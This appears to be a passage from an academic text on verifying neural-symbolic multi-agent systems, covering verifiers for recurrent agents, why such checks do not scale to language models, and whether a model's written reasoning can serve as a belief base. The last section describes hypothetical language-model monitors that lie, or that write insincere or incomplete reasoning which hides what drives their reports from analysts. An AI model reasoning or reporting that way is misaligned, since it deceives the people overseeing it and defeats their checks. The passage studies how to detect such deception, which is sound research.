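*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) extends interpreted systems to agents that perceive their environment through a neural network. An agent's local state consists of a private part and a percept, which the network computes. Ordinary program rules then determine the agent's possible actions. The main example has two aircraft with collision-avoidance networks that issue an advisory to the pilots every second. One formula expresses that a pilot can ensure the aircraft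 are safe after k steps.

Their model contains everything needed to define K, but their logic has no operator for it. The logic covers strategies over a limited number of steps, because the problem is undecidable without a limit. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues prove that, without a limit, even whether a system with feed-forward agents can reach a given state is undecidable. Later, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell extended verification to systems with any number of agents built from the same template.

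In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues tested their verifier for agents with memory on simulated control tasks. They used recurrent networks, which pass a hidden state from one step to the next, and stopped any check that reached 10,000 seconds.

| Task | Network | What they checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | two recurrent layers of 32 units | whether its tilt stays below a limit at step 10 | 396 to 553 s, depending on the limit |
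| Balancing a pole on a cart | two recurrent layers of 16 units | whether the pole stays nearly upright and the cart near the centre forever | 5 to 12 s |
| The same | one recurrent layer of 32 units | the same | 41 s for the strictest limit; no answer for two others |

They also checked groups of two and four agents, each with two recurrent layers of 8 units, for time limits of up to 9 steps. The checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

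For the spacecraft, the program first computes a lower and upper bound on each unit's value, which is fast. If these bounds are too loose, it translates the question into linear inequalities with yes-or-no variables. Each unit that computes max(0, x) needs one variable to record whether x is positive, so 64 units over 10 steps need up to 640. The bounds can settle some of these variables in advance. At step 10, this made the program three to four times as fast as the method in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023).

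The check on the pole, by contrast, covers runs of any length. The program looks for an invariant, a set of states that contains all the starting states and that the system can never leave. If the pole is upright in every state of the set, it stays upright forever. This method doesn't always find an answer, since the general problem is undecidable.

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) handles much larger inputs. It checks two six-layer networks that receive the same dashcam image of 230,400 numbers. One network detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses whether to brake. The method tests whether small changes to the image could make the pair violate rules such as "if there is a red light, brake", and takes about 0.09 seconds per image. It confirmed that no violation was possible for 96.8% of the images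 when each number could change by 0.00001, but for none when each could change by 0.001. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, even the larger change is only about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Because the method overestimates the effect of changes, some of the images it failed to confirm may still be safe.

This rule seems to check whether the car acts on its beliefs. "There is a red light" refers to the detector's output, not to the street, so the rule still counts as satisfied if the detector misses a red light and the car accelerates.

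None of these checks uses an operator for knowledge or belief. Hosseini and colleagues note that statements about hidden states would be easy to add to their logic, but the knowledge operator K would also require comparing different runs that lead to the same hidden state.

Some questions about knowledge and belief could be answered without the operator K. If the local state determines the report, "always sincere" means that every report is accurate in the normal runs. A verifier like Hosseini and colleagues' could check this for a small monitor if the environment recorded the monitor's reports. To test "the agent knows p" directly, a solver could search for two runs that end in the same local state, with p true in one and false in the other. This would roughly double the number of variables.

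A search limited to 10 steps can't prove that an agent without a clock knows p, because an eleventh step might lead to the same local state with p false. Adding the time to the local state or finding an invariant would solve this. Methods that overestimate the set of possible states have the same effect as adding states to a model, so they can prove that an agent knows a plain fact but not that it doesn't know it.

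Hosseini and colleagues give an example in which such a method is imprecise. Two units compute max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1. At each step, the network adds the first unit's value to its memory, subtracts the second's, and replaces a negative result with 0. The first value is never larger than the second, so a memory that starts at 0 stays at 0. But the fast method treats the two units as independent, so its upper limits on the memory after the first three steps are 1, 2 and 3. It therefore can't confirm the true claim that the memory is below 2.5 at step 3.

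Language models would be much harder to check than these networks. The spacecraft's network has five inputs, four outputs and about 3,400 weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about eight billion weights, more than two million times as many. Transformers also multiply activations together, which linear inequalities can only approximate. Later steps take longer to check, and the spacecraft checks took about twice as long for step 10 as for step 8. If the time kept doubling every two steps, checking step 100 would take about 500 million years. A language model takes one step per token, and a one-page answer has several hundred tokens.

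For language models, researchers therefore have to rely on sampling. If they find no false reports in 3,000 independent normal runs, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate of false reports in such runs is below 0.1%. This supports a claim about a degree of belief, but not a claim that the model always knows what it reports, because a false report in one rare run would refute that.

The theory of such mixed systems is also at an early stage. In *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems*, Gutierrez (2026) says that formal foundations for systems with several agents remain limited, and introduces a game-theoretic model that combines networks' probabilistic output with strategic reasoning.

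### Written reasoning as a belief base

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text seems to be a ready-made belief base, since it consists of readable sentences and the model computes its answer partly from them. Suppose the monitor is a language model that writes "the reading is 'closed', but the operator wants to hear 'open'", and then reports that the valve is open. If we count the sentences as beliefs, the report is a lie.

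But not every sentence in such a text is a belief. "Suppose the valve is open" introduces an assumption, and the model may reject a conclusion two lines after writing it. Someone has to decide which sentences belong in the belief base and when to remove them.

The text may also leave out information that affects the answer. Researchers can measure this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the answer changes and whether the text mentions the hint. Suppose the hint changes the answers to 50 of 200 questions, and the text mentions it in 30 of those cases. In the other 20, the hint affected the answer without appearing in the text, except where the answer changed because of random sampling. A base built from this text would be incomplete, and an analyst who relied on it could miss lies.

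Conversely, a sentence in the text may have no effect on the answer. Researchers can replace "the reading is 'closed'" with "the reading is 'open'" and let the model continue. If the model reports the same thing and acts the same way in every case, the sentence is weak evidence of a belief. But the original reading is still in the prompt, so the model may detect the error and answer from the prompt instead. The test is more informative if the researchers also remove the reading from the prompt.

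Developers' figures for how well a model's written reasoning matches its computation have the same limits as these tests. They are averages over particular prompts, so they don't show whether any one text is complete. They also apply only to the version of the model the developer tested. If later training rewards reasoning that looks honest, the text may look more honest without any change in how the model arrives at its answers.

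The model also asserts its written reasoning, so that reasoning can be insincere too. If the reading is "closed" but the monitor writes "the reading is 'open'" and then reports an open valve, its report agrees with the beliefs stated in its reasoning. An analyst who looked only at the text would call the report sincere.

In a staged setting, an analyst can check the reasoning in the same way as the reports, by testing whether its sentences are true in the normal runs. The analyst can also compare the reasoning with a probe. Suppose the text reads "open" and the probe's answer is "closed". If changing the activations the probe reads makes the model stop the pump, there is good reason not to use the text as the belief base in that case. If changing them has no effect on anything the model does, the disagreement may only mean that the probe found information the model doesn't use.
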